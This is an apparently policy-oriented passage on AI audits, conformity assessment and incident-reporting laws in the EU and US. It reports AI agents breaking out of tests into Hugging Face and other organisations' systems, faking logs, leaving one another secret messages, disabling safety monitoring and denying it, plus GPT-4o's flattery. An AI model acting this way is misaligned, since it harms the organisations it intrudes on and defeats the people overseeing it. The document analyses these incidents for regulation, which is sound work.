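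The maker of the hiring software would have two main sets of duties. The risk management rules require it to look for foreseeable dangers throughout the software's life, such as the software ranking women lower than equally qualified men. It must reduce these dangers and test the software against limits it has set beforehand. The quality management rules require the company itself to have written procedures for design, testing, data and changes, clear responsibilities, and a system for monitoring the software after sale.

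Who checks all this depends on the type of system. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) traces the routes through the Act and the product laws it refers to.

| Type of high-risk system | Who assesses it | Does an outside body return to check the company's procedures? |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics, if the maker fully applies European standards | The maker or an outside body, as the maker prefers | Only if the maker chose an outside body |
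| Biometrics, if it does not | An outside body | Yes |
| Other listed uses, such as hiring and education | The maker | No |
| AI in products such as machines and medical devices | Usually an outside body, under that product's own law | Under some product laws |

The outside body is normally a private firm that a government has approved and the maker hires. No outside body assesses the hiring software. Its maker assesses itself, however much harm a bad ranking could do, and the required procedure includes only one assessment of the maker's quality system.

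Jacobs and colleagues work for Germany's accreditation body, which vets such firms, so they have a professional interest in outside assessment, but their reasons are good. A single inspection reveals little about a system that keeps learning or whose workings nobody can explain, so the assessor needs to know how the company deals with surprises. Only repeated visits can show whether staff follow their written procedures. Jacobs and colleagues also want the system itself examined, and they found that the Act often doesn't require both kinds of assessment.

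For AI in products, the Act uses the assessment procedure from the product's own law. Lawmakers mostly wrote those laws without AI in mind, and some of the procedures include no audit of the maker's quality system. The European Commission proposed adding such an audit in its 2025 Digital Omnibus. The same proposal dropped the requirement for an outside body to examine the AI's technical documentation and, where necessary, test the AI. Under the full quality assurance route, the body could then have approved a company's procedures without examining the AI.

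Another gap is that the AI Act does not count AI as high-risk when the product containing it needs no outside assessment. Custom-made medical software can belong to the highest risk class for medical devices if a decision based on its output could kill a patient. But most custom-made devices are exempt from outside assessment, so the Act's high-risk requirements do not apply to the software.

*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) describes a small-scale self-assessment of the software for an art installation in which a camera reads viewers' expressions and the film changes in response. The researchers used a long questionnaire from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. The first round showed that the data included too little information about people's age and race to judge whether the software was fair, so they rebuilt the system with better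 data. Technical tests then revealed further faults, including inconsistent performance. The final version was more accurate and met the criteria they examined.

This is direct evidence that an assessment can improve a product, though it comes from one small system whose developers were also its assessors. It also shows how much freedom self-assessment allows. Autischer and colleagues covered reliability and fairness, two of the questionnaire's six subjects, and left out others with the same risk rating for lack of time. They disclosed this, but a company in a hurry might not, and no outsider would check.

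Their assessment would not have satisfied the law anyway. Emotion recognition falls under biometrics, and makers of biometric systems may assess themselves only if they fully apply European standards, which the standards bodies had not finished.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Companies that did not want to wait for the European standards could turn to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI published in December 2023. To certify a company, auditors check that it has an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and reviews its own procedures. As with other management standards, a certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year.

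The certificate applies to the organisation, not to any product. Autischer and colleagues note that the standard is not a technical specification for individual systems, and that certification does not automatically make a company compliant with the AI Act.

Suppose two certified companies sell health chatbots. One has decided to tolerate the omission of a kidney warning in one answer out of 100, and the other in one out of 10,000. If both have recorded their reasons, followed their procedures and reviewed the results, both can keep their certificates. A hospital choosing between the chatbots would not learn of this hundredfold difference unless it asked each company for its limits and test results.

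The auditor may not be able to judge those results either. According to Jacobs and colleagues, accreditation for auditing management systems does not by itself make a firm competent to assess technical systems. European accreditors therefore recommend that such firms also prove their knowledge of the product when they assess products under EU law. An auditor without that knowledge might confirm that a company tests its chatbot every month but miss that the 3,000 test questions are 30 templates with different names filled in.

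### Where varying outputs strain these rules

Certifying the process still requires repeatable results, because much of the process is testing. A standard has to describe each test precisely enough that independent laboratories get consistent results. Bisconti and Galisai suggest that laboratories compare failure rates instead of individual answers, but somebody still has to decide which rate is acceptable. A general AI standard cannot set that rate, because a share of missed cases that is tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. Bisconti and Galisai propose that general standards define the types of test, and that separate standards for medicine, transport and other sectors set the pass marks. Until the sector standards exist, each maker has to choose its own pass marks.

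Changes after the assessment cause another problem. The AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot that advises on creditworthiness and looks up documents before it answers. Three weeks after the assessment, its maker updates the documents, and the share of answers containing invented facts rises from 4% to 9%. The model has not changed, so nobody orders a new assessment. New instructions to the model could have the same effect.

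The example is hypothetical, and Paul and Nandy make the legal gap look a little simpler than it is. The Act's definition covers any change, including one outside the model, that the maker did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance. An unplanned change to the documents could qualify. But a maker that had listed weekly document updates in its plans would not need a new assessment, whatever the updates did, and if it did not test after each update, it would not know that anything had gone wrong. The FDA's change control plans deal with this better, because they pair each planned change with a check.

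Such a check need not cost much. If the maker asked the same 500 questions before and after the update, it would expect about 20 bad answers the first time and 45 the second. That difference is more than three times what chance would normally produce. A regulator could require a short test after every change to the product, whether or not the model changed, and a full reassessment only if the results shifted.

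Paul and Nandy have written software that compares a digital fingerprint of the documents with the one taken at the assessment, and monitors the instructions, the model's settings and the outputs. Minor changes trigger an automatic retest within four hours. More serious changes also trigger a human review within 48 hours, and an unexpected new ability triggers a full reassessment. On two commercial products, the software found everything that a manual expert audit had found, with about 75% less labour. This shows that it can replace much of the auditors' routine work, though both methods may have missed some faults.

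The software also cannot set the pass mark. The Act requires "appropriate levels" of accuracy and robustness but gives no number, so the maker derives one from its own earlier results and the state of the art. The maker must declare and justify the number, which at least lets an auditor dispute it.

### New audit schemes in the United States

American lawmakers have focused on creating a profession of AI auditors. In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two bills on the subject. SB 813, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets up a voluntary scheme in which "independent verification organisations" assess AI systems. According to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, these organisations will need suitable expertise, credible methods and independence from the companies they assess, and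 working groups will help identify safety standards. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and integrity.

Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told CIO Dive that she sees the laws as a first step toward a system with more required audits. She added that audits work best against a defined set of expectations. California's working groups have not yet produced those expectations.

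The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would make audits compulsory at two levels. The lower level would cover a developer of frontier models that, over the previous three years, took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The developer would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and hire an auditor every year to report whether it follows the plan, even if the plan commits it to little. The developer and the auditor could not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee could not depend on the findings.

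The upper level applies to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. They must also hire a government-licensed verification organisation to judge whether the plan and its execution are adequate. The organisation reports at least every six months and sends each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot ask for changes first. The developer has 14 days to describe what it will do about any faults. The assessment also covers models the developer uses only internally.

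The organisation can call a plan adequate only if it concludes that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. The bill gives no method or number for this comparison. Each organisation would propose its own method when applying for a licence, and two organisations could honestly reach opposite conclusions about the same company.

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The audits therefore cover only harm from single large incidents. They would not cover the 200 extra kidney injuries a year from a chatbot with slightly weak warnings, because those injuries arise from thousands of separate conversations.

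The bill's sponsors introduced it on 23 July 2026. In August one of them, Suhas Subramanyam, was pressing for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). LegiScan still listed the bill as pending in committee in early September (*FRONTIER Act*, 2026). OpenAI endorsed the outside audits on 15 September, its first support for such a federal requirement (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, 2026). As of 17 September, none of the 11 AI bills that committees had approved over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

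### Who chooses and pays the auditor

All these schemes depend on auditors reporting what they find. The best evidence on whether they do comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with a high potential for pollution must hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan described an experiment with this system in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013).

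The researchers divided 473 factories at random into two groups. One group continued to choose and pay its own auditors. In the other, the researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random and paid a fixed fee from a central fund. They also sent independent technicians to repeat some of the measurements, and in the second year they paid auditors more for accurate reports. Technicians also took readings at factories in the first group to find out how honestly their auditors reported.

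Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when 59% actually did. A suspicious number of the reported readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to report a factory as compliant when it was not. The factories they audited then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, enough to move a factory from the middle of the ranking to about 42nd cleanest out of 100. The worst polluters made most of the reductions.

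Because the researchers changed several things at once, nobody can say how much of the effect came from random assignment, the central fund, the repeated measurements or the bonus. A government that copies only one of these changes cannot count on the full effect, and the FRONTIER Act would copy few of them.

| In the Gujarat experiment | In the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|
| Researchers assigned auditors at random | The developer chooses its auditor |
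| A central fund paid a fixed fee | The developer pays, but the fee may not depend on the findings |
| Technicians repeated a sample of the measurements | The government may order a repeat assessment, but does not have to |
| Auditors earned more for accuracy in the second year | A verification organisation can lose its licence if models it approved prove inadequate |

The ban on fees that depend on the findings removes only the most direct pressure on auditors, who may still soften a report in the hope of being hired again. This pressure could be stronger in AI than in Gujarat, because very few companies have spent $10 billion on AI development. With six such companies and three verification organisations, each organisation would have two clients on average, and losing one would halve its income from these assessments. The threat of losing a licence gives auditors a reason to be strict,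 but it may seem remote, since most models will never cause a catastrophe, however badly they are assessed.

A government could adopt the Gujarat arrangement with a small change to the bill. Developers would pay into a fund, and the government would assign the assessors. Some developers would object that a randomly chosen assessor may know little about their systems. The government could address this by choosing at random only from assessors with the right expertise.

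Repeating measurements is harder to transfer to AI systems, but not because their outputs vary. A chimney's emissions also vary from day to day, so an honest auditor and an honest technician will get different readings. Those differences go in both directions, whereas the Gujarat auditors erred mostly in the factories' favour. The same reasoning applies to the chatbot. Suppose an auditor reports a failure rate of one in 1,000, and a second team marks 3,000 fresh answers and finds 15 failures instead of the expected three. If the reported rate were correct, chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a million times.

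But the two teams have to agree on what counts as a failure. Chimney emissions can be measured, whereas the adequacy of a risk plan is a matter of opinion, and if a second team disagrees with an assessor, the assessor can always say that reasonable people differ. The Gujarat findings therefore support repeating the tests within an AI audit more clearly than they support repeating the overall judgement.

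### Whether planning changes results

Honest audits help little if good procedures do not lead to better results. Lori Bennear tested whether they do in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007). Fourteen American states had passed laws requiring factories to plan how they would reduce toxic chemicals, though many of these laws did not require factories to carry out their plans. Bennear compared changes in factories' toxic releases in these states with changes elsewhere. Releases fell by about 30% more under the planning laws, but the extra reductions appeared only in the first six years or so.

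The result suggests that even a duty to plan can change behaviour. But the comparison was not randomised, so states that passed such laws may have differed in other ways that affected pollution. The figures also came from the factories themselves, which had to report a chemical only if they used more than a certain amount. A factory that dropped just below this threshold would seem to have eliminated its releases of that chemical. In a 2008 study of Massachusetts, Bennear estimated that this effect could account for up to 40% of the reported decline there.

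The early gains plausibly came about because wasted chemicals cost money. Managers who had to study their use of solvents would have found savings they had overlooked, and after some years they would have run out of easy ones. An AI developer can expect similar gains from studying failures that annoy its customers. It has less to gain from studying harms to other people, such as job applicants whom its client rejects unfairly, so a duty to plan without a duty to act will probably achieve less there. Bennear could also measure results because a public register lists how many pounds of each chemical American factories report releasing. AI developers publish no comparable figure, so a researcher studying AI planning rules in the same way would have little data.

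*Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010), by David Levine and Michael Toffel, is about ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management. Like the closely related ISO/IEC 42001, ISO 9001 is used to certify an organisation's procedures. Levine and Toffel studied nearly 1,000 Californian companies, matching those that adopted the standard with similar ones that did not. The adopters were far more likely to survive, and their sales, employment and wages grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not.

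Matching companies on their past size and industry cannot remove every difference between them. A company with ambitious managers may be more likely both to seek a certificate and to grow, so some of the growth may not be due to the standard. The small effect on injuries is more relevant to AI. ISO 9001 concerns meeting customers' requirements, not safety, and the study found much clearer gains for the business than for safety. ISO/IEC 42001 does deal with risks to people, so it might improve safety more, but a company could also benefit from that certificate mainly by winning customers. Levine and Toffel did not measure whether the companies' products improved.

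### The PIP breast implants

A process certificate can fail badly when a company wants to deceive its auditor, as the French breast implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) did. PIP held a valid European certificate under full quality assurance, issued by TÜV Rheinland, a German inspection firm separate from TÜV Austria. After surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures, French inspectors visited the factory in March 2010 and found that PIP had been filling most of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical kind. Around 300,000 women in many countries had received PIP implants.

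TÜV Rheinland had visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and had announced every visit. PIP hid the evidence beforehand. The inspectors did not test the implants or check PIP's purchase records, which could have shown how little medical silicone it was buying. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that certifiers had no general duty to test devices, check such records or make unannounced visits unless they had evidence that something was wrong. PIP's founder went to prison for fraud. TÜV Rheinland said it was also a victim of the fraud, but a Paris appeal court found it negligent in 2021.

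A laboratory could have exposed PIP by buying a few implants and analysing the gel. This supports Jacobs and colleagues' objection to the Digital Omnibus proposal, which would have let a body approve some AI products through full quality assurance without testing the AI. A chatbot auditor would need more samples, about 300 to detect a failure rate of 1%, but collecting them would still be a small job.

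Fraud like PIP's may be rarer in AI than neglect, but announced visits are also a poor way to find neglect. Staff can complete a year's missing risk reviews in the week before the auditor comes. Tamper-proof logs would help, because they record when someone ran a test or changed an instruction. An auditor could pick a date at random and ask to see the chatbot's full log for that day.

The EU drew this kind of lesson for medical devices. Since its 2017 regulation, certifiers have had to make unannounced visits at least once every five years and test samples of the product. The threat of lawsuits from patients also gives certifiers a reason to be careful. The House of Representatives' bill would largely remove that threat for licensed verification organisations by letting injured people sue them only for wilful misconduct that caused a death or serious physical injury. The immunity might persuade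 more firms to enter a risky new business, but losing the licence would then be almost the only penalty for careless work.

### How supporters of process rules reply

Supporters of process rules can answer that Gujarat and PIP are evidence against weak audits, not against the rules, and they seem to be right. The Gujarat auditors were measuring emissions, so their false reports concerned results rather than procedures. When researchers changed the auditors' incentives, the reports became more accurate and pollution fell. This means that the rules for hiring, paying and checking auditors matter as much as the standard the auditors apply. Europe's AI Act does not require an outside auditor for most of the high-risk systems it lists.

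Bisconti and Galisai argue that without a common standard, every company would invent its own proof of safety, and assessors would have to evaluate a different kind of evidence from each one. A standard that fixes what the documents must contain makes them comparable, even while the pass marks are missing. Comparable documents would also let a researcher study AI as Bennear studied toxic chemicals, but only if companies have to record results as well as procedures, such as the number of failures they found and how long they took to repair each one.

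Process rules can also cover decisions that no test of the product would reveal. OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o after it passed the company's standard tests, although some expert testers had doubts. An outside laboratory running the same tests would have passed the model too. Even without knowing that the fault would be flattery, an auditor of the company's procedures could have asked what happens when an expert tester objects to a release, and could have required somebody to investigate the objection and sign a decision before the release went ahead.

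## Incident reports: what data from deployed systems reveal and miss

Incident reports require less foresight than audits, because an auditor has to think of a question beforehand, such as what happens when an expert tester objects to a release. Users noticed GPT-4o's flattery even though OpenAI had no test for it and the model worded each compliment differently. But a report reaches a regulator only if somebody notices the failure, attributes it to the AI system and submits the report.

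*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, describes California's frontier AI law as a way to gather this kind of evidence while lawmakers are still unsure what to require. The quality of the evidence depends on how many failures get through all three steps.

### How many failures reach the regulator

Suppose that over a year 1,000 people injure their kidneys because the health chatbot left out its warning. Mild kidney injury often has no symptoms, so perhaps 400 of them find out, usually from a blood test. Their doctors may suspect the ibuprofen but will not hear about the chatbot unless the patients mention it. If one in ten of the 400 links the injury to the chatbot, 40 cases remain. If somebody files a report in a quarter of those, the regulator receives ten reports.

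These figures are invented, but underreporting on this scale does happen. In 1986, before American hospitals were legally required to report problems with medical devices, the US General Accounting Office estimated that fewer than 1% of device problems in hospitals reached the FDA.

The losses also differ greatly between kinds of failure, as two more invented examples show.

| | Kidney injuries | Insulting answers | Robotaxi collisions |
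|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Somebody notices | 400 | 950 | 990 |
| Somebody attributes it to the AI system | 40 | 950 | 990 |
| Somebody reports it | 10 | 95 | 970 |

A regulator who relied on the number of reports would think insults were nearly ten times as common as kidney injuries. Trends in reports can also mislead. If news stories about chatbots and kidneys raised the share of patients who connected their injury to a chatbot from 10% to 30%, reports would triple while the number of injuries stayed the same.

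Even a company with complete logs can fail to notice an incident. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,000 of its own test logs and found three cases in which its models had entered real organisations' systems, as one of its managers told California lawmakers in August (transcript in CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). The evidence was already in the logs, but apparently nobody had looked for it.

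Hugging Face had trouble identifying the source of the attack. The attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours, according to KQED, and the company could tell that an AI agent had carried it out. But the public didn't learn whose agent it was until OpenAI came forward, five days after Hugging Face announced the breach. A smaller victim might have mistaken the attack for ordinary crime.

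### What the law counts as an incident

People who notice a failure and attribute it to an AI system must report it only if it meets a legal definition. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act covers providers of high-risk systems, so it will have little effect until the EU's postponed rules for those systems apply. The FRONTIER Act, a bill pending in the U.S. House of Representatives, uses most of California's definition but drops some of its conditions. The table compares the three definitions, using AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) for the Californian text.

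| | SB 53 | Article 73 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights | Only if it causes death or injury | Only if it leads to a harm listed below | Yes |
| Loss of control of a model | Only if it causes death or injury | Only if it leads to a harm listed below | Yes |
| A model deceives its developer to evade controls | Only outside a test meant to provoke this, and if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe | Only if it leads to a harm listed below | Same as SB 53 |
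| Other harm | A catastrophe: one incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | Same as SB 53 |
| Usual deadline | 15 days from discovery | 15 days from awareness; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or widespread breaches | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that it happened |
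| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | No separate deadline | 24 hours |

Article 73 is the only one of these that could cover hiring software that ranks women lower than equally qualified men, because such ranking may breach laws against discrimination. It also covers a single death if a high-risk system led to it.

None of the three would cover the case of the woman hospitalised with kidney failure after using a general-purpose chatbot. Harm to one person is not a catastrophe in the American sense, and nobody lost control of the model. The AI Act does not list general health advice as a high-risk use. If the chatbot were a medical device, Article 73 would leave her injury to the EU's separate rules on devices. The three also do not cover the 200 extra kidney injuries a year from a weakly worded warning, or a model that explains how to make a weapon to someone who then does nothing with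 it.

Developers of general-purpose models who have signed the EU's Code of Practice must report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on severity, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). They must look for incidents in news reports, research and public databases, and give outsiders a way to report them. Their reports must cover the chain of events and the root cause, with updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the problem. SB 53 requires only the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model.

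### The first test of California's law

Many people had expected SB 53 to cover events like the break-in at Hugging Face. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, checked the break-in against each part of the law's definition of a reportable incident. Three of the four categories require actual harm of a kind that did not occur. The fourth, deception of the developer, has several conditions. The agents had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions to steal the answers to a test, but in July nobody outside the company knew whether they had tried to hide it. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill, not to provoke a real attack, so the exception for tests probably did not apply. The hardest condition to meet was a materially greater risk of catastrophe, since the break-in injured nobody and cost little. New York and Illinois use the same definition,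 so their laws would give the same result.

On 10 August a deputy director of California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, told lawmakers that the incident "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. Later that month the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation, which found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, and that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. These findings greatly strengthen the case that deception occurred, though the incident might still not meet the condition about catastrophe. But the state had already given its view, and the evidence emerged only because OpenAI chose to let investigators in. The investigators had agreed not to examine how well the company responded.

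Arnold and Llerena object that a developer may need a full investigation to know whether an incident must be reported, even though the report is meant to prompt that investigation. The FRONTIER Act would reduce this problem by making "loss of control" reportable even without injury and by starting the deadline at a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. But the bill does not define loss of control, so a company could still argue that agents pursuing their assigned task were never out of control.

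The number of reports developers have filed under SB 53 is not public. *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, from the California Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), describes a confidential portal for filing them, and the law exempts the reports from public-records requests. The first yearly summary, due on 1 January 2027 according to Cal OES's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, will contain only anonymous, combined figures. In August Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying. If the summary shows no incidents, readers will not be able to tell whether nothing serious happened, or whether something did but went unnoticed or fell outside the definition of an incident.

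OpenAI itself has asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The state's November recommendations also include broader incident reporting (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

### Automated vehicles: crashes per mile

Regulators can learn a lot from crash reports for automated vehicles because the definition of a reportable crash is simple. In June 2021, NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes in which automated driving was on at impact or within the 30 seconds before it. Companies do not have to decide whether their software was at fault. NHTSA publishes the reports, so outsiders can count them.

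Incident counts are hard to interpret without a *denominator*, the amount of use that produced them. NHTSA's order does not require companies to report their mileage, but Waymo publishes its own. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues (2025), who work for Waymo, compared crashes over its first 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury and 92% fewer in which a pedestrian was hurt. Serious-injury crashes are rare, so the 85% figure is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 39% to 99%. Waymo's later figures, which cover more than twice the distance, also show fewer crashes of both kinds.

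The comparison has to account for crashes that human drivers don't report. NHTSA estimates that about 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police. Suppose human drivers have 100 injury crashes over some distance, of which the police record 68, while automated cars have 75 over the same distance and report them all. Raw counts would make the automated cars look about 10% more dangerous, although they had 25% fewer injury crashes. Kusano and colleagues adjusted for this. Their employer has an interest in the result, but other researchers can check the crash counts and dispute the adjustments, which they cannot do for any chatbot.

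The data still cannot show whether self-driving cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers, the question Kalra and Paddock raised. At the national rate they used, human drivers would cause about 0.6 deaths in 56.7 million miles, so having no deaths over that distance would be weak evidence that self-driving cars are safer.

The order also covers only crashes. When Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses, they usually hit nobody, so there was no crash to report. The school district in Austin, Texas, counted the violations using cameras on its buses. Without those cameras, a serious and repeated fault could have stayed out of the federal data until a car hit a child.

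### What Cruise left out

A required report can still be incomplete. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet.

Cruise's first reports to NHTSA described the collision but left out the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging from another government agency, not from Cruise. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. The company later admitted to filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and paid a $500,000 criminal fine.

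Cruise omitted what regulators most needed to know, which was that its car had pulled over with a person underneath. A human driver had caused the first impact, and perhaps no car could have avoided the second. But the software that made the car pull over was running on every Cruise car, and the company recalled all 950 of them to correct it.

Regulators found out because there was a video and more than one agency was asking questions. If an agent's developer left the worst ten minutes of the activity log out of its summary, a regulator with only that summary would have little to compare it with. Bisconti and Galisai want tamper-proof logs for investigations, which would make such omissions riskier if the regulator is allowed to read them.

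### Few reports about medical devices

American makers of medical devices must tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused, and about malfunctions that could cause them if they happened again. In *A General Framework for Governing Marketed AI/ML Medical Devices* (2025), Boris Babic and colleagues examined these reports for roughly 950 AI devices authorised between 2010 and 2023. They found an average of about one report per device over the whole period. A handful of products accounted for nearly all the reports, so most devices had none.

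The three steps suggest that this does not mean the devices rarely fail. Suppose a program that marks bleeding on brain scans misses a bleed. It produces no alarm, so nothing alerts the radiologist to the error. If another doctor finds the bleed a day later, she will probably blame the radiologist, and may not know that the hospital uses such a program. Babic and colleagues add that the FDA's reporting system was designed for devices that break, and has no good place to record that a program has become less accurate because the hospital's patients have changed.

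Recalls are somewhat better evidence because the maker or the FDA has confirmed a fault. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), Branden Lee and colleagues linked 60 of 950 AI devices to 182 recalls, most often for errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Devices without published clinical testing were more likely to be recalled, which suggests that testing could have found some of these faults before sale.

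The FDA has raised the idea of accepting less evidence before sale in return for more afterwards. The current incident reports could not provide that later evidence, so the agency would have to rely on the other monitoring it suggests, such as clinicians' reviews of sampled conversations.

### News reports and voluntary disclosure

No law requires incident reports for most AI systems, so researchers rely on public collections. The best known, the AI Incident Database, opened in 2020 and draws mainly on news stories. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 incidents in it for 2024, 56% more than the year before. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that finds incidents by scanning the news automatically.

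That increase could reflect more failures, more use of AI or more interest from journalists, and there is no way to tell which from the database. A faked video of a politician is likely to be in it several times, while a benefits office that wrongly turns down one applicant in 100 may never appear. The collections are still useful for learning what kinds of failure are possible. An assessor writing test questions for a chatbot could search them for cases she had not thought of.

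Companies know about incidents that journalists do not. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). No reporting law required OpenAI to publish them, and they include details that outsiders could hardly have found. In two cases, agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and one agent then falsely denied having done so, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

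But the company chose when to publish and whom to tell first. In June an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Mission Local reports that a Reuters investigation revealed another case, in which agents hijacked a German website in May.

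The three reporting provisions would not have solved the Australian problem. Under each, the company reports to a regulator or, in an emergency, to the police or a similar authority, but none requires it to warn the organisation whose systems its agent has entered. The victim needs that warning first, because it has to close the security hole and find out what the agent took.

### Design choices

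*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) compares reporting in nine safety-critical industries and lists seven choices that designers face, including who reports, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters stay anonymous and whether reports cover events that did no harm. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) identifies difficulties for AI, including inconsistent definitions, late detection and weak incentives to disclose.

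Voluntary reporting puts candid companies at a disadvantage. A company that publishes 19 cases looks worse than a rival that publishes none, even if the rival has had 50. Compulsory reporting removes this disadvantage only if regulators can catch companies that stay silent, which requires a source other than the company itself, such as its employees, its victims or random checks of its logs. SB 53 lets members of the public file reports, but the state has to review only those from developers.

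Confidentiality makes it easier to be frank and protects details that attackers could use. But it also prevents outsiders from finding errors, as they could with the crash data. A regulator could compromise by publishing what happened but not who was involved. This works less well in an industry with very few companies. Almost any description of the Hugging Face incident, for example, would identify OpenAI. The regulator could instead delay publication until the developer has fixed the fault, as security researchers often do with software flaws.

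A regulator should ask how many times a system was used as well as how many incidents were reported. If one device has 100 reports from ten million uses and another has ten reports from 100,000, the second fails ten times as often despite having fewer reports. Anthropic gave both numbers in its review, which allows a rough rate of one intrusion for every 47,000 test logs to be calculated. No rate can be calculated from OpenAI's 19 cases. SB 53 does not require developers to state how many conversations or agent runs they had, although this would be among the easiest figures for them to supply.

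### Learning from near misses

One objection to incident reports is that somebody has to be hurt first. Aviation partly addressed this after a crash in December 1974, when a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

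The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975, but many pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports. Its staff remove names and other identifying details before sharing the reports. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid an FAA penalty, unless the event involved a crime or an accident. The programme has since received more than two million reports. NASA warns against using them to calculate how often something happens, because nobody knows what share of events pilots report.

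Near misses far outnumber injuries, so a regulator can learn from them sooner. Suppose the health chatbot leaves out its warning for 10,000 users a year, of whom 2,000 take ibuprofen and 20 are injured. If 1% of injuries lead to a report, the regulator can expect one report every five years. The maker's logs, by contrast, record all 10,000 bad answers each year, starting on the first day.

Users are poor reporters of near misses. A pilot who almost hits a mountain usually knows it, but a user who never saw a warning does not know that one was missing, and has no reason to think about it if she comes to no harm. Pharmacists and doctors are better placed to report near misses because they sometimes catch bad advice before a patient acts on it. Staff at AI companies are also better placed because they see agents attempt actions that a safeguard then blocks. They might report more of these attempts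 to a body that cannot fine their employers than to a regulator.

Many airlines now supplement voluntary reports with software that searches data from routine flights for warning signs, such as an approach that was too steep, even when the landing went well. AI developers could search their logs in a similar way and report the number of blocked break-ins or missing warnings per million runs. The logs would also supply the total number of runs needed to calculate these rates. The search would still miss problems it was not written to find, so developers would also need people to read a random sample of the logs. Regulators would need to check that a falling count did not come from a weaker search.

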